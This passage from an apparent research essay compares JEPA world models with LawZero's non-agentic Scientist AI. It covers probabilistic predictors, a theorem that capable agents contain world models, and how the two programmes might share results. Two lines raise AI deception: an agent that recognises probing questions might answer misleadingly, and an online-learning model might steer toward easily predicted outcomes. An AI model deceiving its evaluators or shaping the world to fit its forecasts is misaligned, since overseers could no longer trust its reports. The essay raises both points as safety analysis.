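The first part trains the Predictor's explanations of the dataset *D*ₙ. The second trains its forecasts, which are based on those explanations, and sg stops this training from changing the explanations. Without sg, training could favour a false account of the past because of the forecasts it leads to. V-JEPA 2's second stage is similar, because the encoder is frozen and can't change to make the effects of robot movements easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet analysed whether their split loss satisfies the formal definition of consequence-invariance.

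The second stage of V-JEPA 2 only partly meets the condition on interventions, because people chose the movements in Droid while watching the scene. Suppose an operator moves a cup slowly because they know it is full, but the camera doesn't show what is in the cup. In the recordings, fast movements then occur only with empty cups, and the model may learn that moving a cup fast never spills anything. Recordings of random movements, which made up most of Nakamura and colleagues' data, avoid this problem and would help a planner and a question-answering system equally.

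More recent work from LeCun's group moves further away from Bengio's conditions. In *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), a world model keeps learning while a planner uses it. The planner carries out its first few actions, the model adjusts its weights to reduce the error in its last prediction, and the planner plans again. Even one adjustment per round substantially improved the planner's success.

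The adjustment breaks the rule even though it doesn't reward reaching the goal, because the results of the system's own actions change the model that guides its next actions. Weights that lead the robot to easily predicted places produce small errors and so change little, while other weights keep changing. This could create a weak version of the incentive in LawZero's example of the footballer who loses on purpose to make a forecast come true. LawZero could avoid this by using only weights saved before the robot started moving.

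### JEPAs that predict probabilities

V-JEPA 2 predicts a single embedding, and its loss is the absolute error. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0 if the tea stays in the cup and 10 if it spills, and the chance of a spill is 5%. The expected error of a prediction *q* between 0 and 10 is

0.95*q* + 0.05(10 − *q*) = 0.5 + 0.9*q*,

which is lowest at *q* = 0. The best prediction is therefore that nothing spills. With squared error, the best prediction would be 0.5, a state that never occurs. A guardrail needs to know about the 5%, and neither prediction contains it.

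*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) replaces the single prediction with a probability distribution over future embeddings. (The V stands for "variational", not "video" as in V-JEPA.) Huang tested the method on a simulated system in which each observation is 20 numbers that mix a four-number signal with a distractor of adjustable strength. With the strongest distractor, a linear readout recovered 87% of the signal's variance from VJEPA, 93% from an ordinary JEPA and 58% from a model that predicts raw observations. Predicting embeddings helped to filter out the distractor, but adding probabilities did not improve accuracy. The test involved no actions, and the scores don't show whether the predicted probabilities were right.

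Huang also proposes multiplying the predicted distribution by a second one that expresses a goal. An engineer could then train the dynamics model once and change the goal without retraining. This is convenient for a planner, but it would bias a forecast towards the goal. Suppose the dynamics model predicts that a cup will be at position 0, the goal is to have it at 10, and both distributions are normal with equal variance. Their product is centred on 5. A non-agentic system could use the predicted distribution but would have to leave out the goal distribution.

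In *UWM-JEPA*, Radha and Goktas (2026) try to keep a model from losing uncertainty when it predicts several steps in a row. They represent a situation as a density matrix, a table of numbers from quantum physics that can describe a weighted mixture of possible states. The predictor network can transform these states but can't change their weights, so the total uncertainty stays constant.

In a small simulation, UWM-JEPA predicted whether a hidden velocity would be positive five steps later with 77% accuracy. A comparison model of the same size always gave the same answer and scored 53%. However, UWM-JEPA still scored 73% without information about the actions, so most of its advantage did not depend on that information. In a related test, neither model's predictions stayed accurate beyond ten steps.

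Radha and Goktas also found that their model came to ignore actions when it learned from recordings in the usual way. The action-dependent part of the predictor network shrank to about 3% of the size of the rest. The recorded future already contains the effect of the action, so the model could match it without using the action as input. They solved this by having a simulator play out other, randomly chosen actions from the same state, which made the two parts about equally large. Recordings of the real world don't include such alternatives. V-JEPA 2-AC learned to use actions when trained only on recordings, so the failure isn't universal, but anyone in either programme who builds a system to answer "what if" questions should test for it.

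Huang (2026), in *MDN-VJEPA*, comes closest to what a guardrail needs. This model predicts a mixture of normal distributions over the next embedding *z*′:

*p*(*z*′) = Σₖ *π*ₖ N(*z*′; *μ*ₖ, Σₖ).

Each component *k* is a possible future with its own probability *π*ₖ, centre *μ*ₖ and spread Σₖ. If a robot might pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the model can keep both possibilities, whereas an average of the two would go through the obstacle. In one version, the model chooses a component once for a whole sequence, so a predicted robot doesn't switch sides halfway. A planner can average the penalty over the possible futures. If a spill has a penalty of 100 and a 5% chance, and the other futures have no penalty, the expected penalty is 5. In Huang's controlled experiments, planning with the whole mixture led to substantially better decisions than planning with its average.

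Huang notes, though, that the components can swap places, split or change meaning from one situation to another, so someone still has to find out whether the component with a probability of 0.05 is the one in which the tea spills. The probabilities also come from a single network, so they don't account for the possibility that it has learned the wrong dynamics. Seo and colleagues estimated that possibility by comparing several networks, and the Scientist AI design deals with it by averaging over theories. So although probabilistic JEPAs share an aim with Bengio's programme, their outputs can't yet replace a Predictor's answers.

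### What an agent's choices reveal about the world

Knowledge might also pass from agents to predictors without anyone sharing weights or data. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable agent's choices are enough to reconstruct a model of its environment.

Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can consist of up to *n* subgoals that the agent has to achieve in order, and it can offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent counts as competent if its chance of success is always at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. For *n* greater than 1, the agent's choices then determine an estimate *P̂* with

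|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. For instance, an experimenter could have a robot push a cup 100 times, with its first movement signalling its bet on whether at most 30 pushes or more than 30 will tip the cup. A competent robot bets on the more likely outcome. The experimenter repeats the question with other numbers, and the number at which the robot changes its bet shows roughly how often a push tips the cup.

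Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1. The error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle 11 subgoals, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. An agent that succeeds at long tasks must therefore have learned a good deal about its environment, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, which matter most to a guardrail. If a push tips the cup only 1% of the time, the error with 101 subgoals can be as large as 1.5 percentage points, so the agent might not have learned of the danger at all.

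The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent can observe the state completely, and that it can get from any state to any other. A cup that can break violates the last assumption, because no action restores it. The theorem also does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal such agent's choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

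An experiment with 20 states and five actions recovered the environment's probabilities with a small average error, although the agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim that general agents contain world models to settings in which the agent doesn't observe everything.

The theorem suggests a new source of predictors for Bengio's programme. Richens and colleagues point out that agents may improve faster than explicit models of the world, in which case safety proposals that depend on such models would not keep up. A model extracted from the agent itself would improve as the agent did. However, researchers would have to question the agent about every combination of state, action and next state, which is infeasible for an environment as complex as a real kitchen. An agent could also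 give misleading answers if it recognised the questions. It would then fail at the goals in those questions, and the theorem would no longer apply to it.

The theorem also gives some support to the claim that better predictors speed up work on agents. Every agent that meets its conditions needs a world model, so an easier way to learn one would save work for everyone who builds general agents. Richens and colleagues add that an accurate model is enough, in principle, to find a good way of pursuing any well-defined goal. In practice, the search for good actions can still fail, as it did for Gao and colleagues even with perfect predictions. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan, or that it could use a model someone else had trained.

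### Does training to predict make better agents?

Research on language models initially suggested that predicting and acting conflict. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studied models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. These models were better at writing long, coherent answers but worse at predicting the next word in arbitrary documents. Li and colleagues suggest that the models follow implicit blueprints. When such a model answers the same question several times, certain phrases recur across the answers. Relying on these phrases helps the model keep a long answer coherent but makes it worse at predicting texts that don't contain them.

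If this trade-off is general, companies that turn a good predictor into an agent lose some of its predictive ability. A general trade-off would also support LawZero's plan to keep the Predictor separate from the code that pursues goals.

Later researchers tried to combine the two by rewarding agents for predicting what they would observe next. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested why this works. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. One version earned rewards for predicting the true next observation, a second for predicting an observation from a different moment in the game, and a third at random.

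| Reward for | Correct predictions | Success at first attempt, with a list of possible actions | Tasks solved within 64 attempts, with the list | Success at first attempt, without the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% |
| Wrong observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% |

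With the list of actions, training on random rewards improved first-attempt success almost three quarters as much as training on true observations. Without the list, the agent trained on true observations did worse than the other two. Much of the gain seems to come from better habits. With the list, the untrained model failed to carry out an action in 63% of its steps, and all three kinds of training cut this to below 20%. The trained agents also considered more alternatives and got stuck in loops less often.

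Unlike these agents, RoboJEPA's planner searches through its predictions before acting, and its performance improved as the prediction error fell. Better prediction is therefore most useful to agents that plan explicitly. Che and colleagues' results suggest a smaller benefit for language models that learn to act through reinforcement learning, but those results come from one small model in simple text games.

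### Who would benefit from a new result?

Non-agentic research speeds up work on agents only if it finds something that is useful for acting and that the builders of agents wouldn't soon have found themselves. The first condition is plausible because some non-agentic models need only a small addition to act. V-JEPA 2 needed less than 62 hours of robot data to control an arm, and a short scaffold could make a Predictor choose actions.

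There is also strong demand for agents. Bengio says the world wants them, and LawZero now plans to build one. A company that sells a predictor can expect its customers to ask for an agent as well. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes newer models that predict future observations and actions together, which makes predicting and acting harder to separate.

The strongest argument against one programme speeding up the other is that today's leading agents are language models trained with reinforcement learning, and a better video encoder doesn't help them much with writing software. JEPA is also a small field even within world-model research, accounting for only five of the 163 implementation papers in Wang and colleagues' survey.

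Bengio's research is more relevant to commercial agents than LeCun's, even though the Scientist AI is further from completion, because Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to use the same kind of network as a language model. They also argue that the measures that make the Predictor honest make it accurate. If they are right, a company could train a language model on contextualized data and then turn it into an agent with reinforcement learning, gaining the accuracy without accepting the ban on rewards for consequences. The findings of Li and of Che suggest that much of the benefit might be lost in the process, but nobody can tell how much until someone trains such a model.

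A richer organisation can turn a published method into a product sooner. AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, while LawZero has a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, about a fifth as much. But a richer organisation can also afford to discover the method itself, so LawZero's publications may bring the discovery forward by only a few months.

Openness also affects how much work on planning agents helps non-agentic AI. Meta released V-JEPA 2's weights, and Assran and colleagues used public data so that others could reproduce their results. The training method may matter more than the weights. They estimated that training the largest model at full resolution would have taken about 60 years on a single graphics card, and they found a method that was 8.4 times faster. It would take about seven years on one card, or five days on 512 cards. A laboratory with LawZero's funds could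 repeat this if it knew the method, but rediscovering it would take much longer.

Companies may not continue to share their methods. In September 2026, TechCrunch reported on secrecy among the companies that build world models. AMI Labs has promised to publish openly, but it has investors and competitors, which may give it reasons to withhold results. LawZero publishes its arguments and designs, although access to a finished Scientist AI would have to be restricted. If these trends continue, builders of agents will learn more from non-agentic research than non-agentic researchers learn from them.

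LawZero can influence this balance through its choice of research topics. Research on the probabilities of rare harms would mostly help guardrails. But LawZero's plan to build its own agent will also require research on how to propose promising actions, which would mostly help agents.

### Transfers that have happened and transfers that could

Several transfers between different uses of a world model have already happened. V-JEPA 2's encoder became part of both a robot planner and a question-answering system. V-JEPA's prediction error could distinguish possible from impossible events without further training. Nakamura and colleagues used the design of a planning model for a safety filter. *MA-JEPA* (2026) uses JEPA predictions to build the state that reinforcement-learning policies use to choose actions. The groups involved all work on planning, robotics or video.

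The documented links between LeCun's and Bengio's programmes are much weaker. The V-JEPA 2 paper and the Scientist AI safety argument both have authors at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, who could easily exchange ideas. But the published Scientist AI design doesn't include a JEPA, and V-JEPA 2 could hardly have used work from LawZero, because Bengio launched LawZero in the same month that Meta released the model.

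The most practical thing to transfer to Bengio's programme would be robot measurements written as statements. LawZero could test their value by training two small Predictors on the same text and giving one of them the measurements as well. It could then ask both whether certain objects would slide, tip or break, and separately what people would say about them. If the measurements help, the Predictor that received them should give more accurate answers about what the objects would do, not simply answers closer to what people would say. The experiment can use existing recordings, so it needs no robot.

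In the other direction, a JEPA planner could adopt LawZero's limit on the predicted probability of harm, using a separate Predictor to estimate that probability from a description in words. To save time, the planner could submit only its final choice instead of every movement it considers, which would take two queries, one about the movement and one about staying still. If the Predictor rejected the movement, the planner would have to search again while avoiding a movement that the Predictor wrongly accepts.
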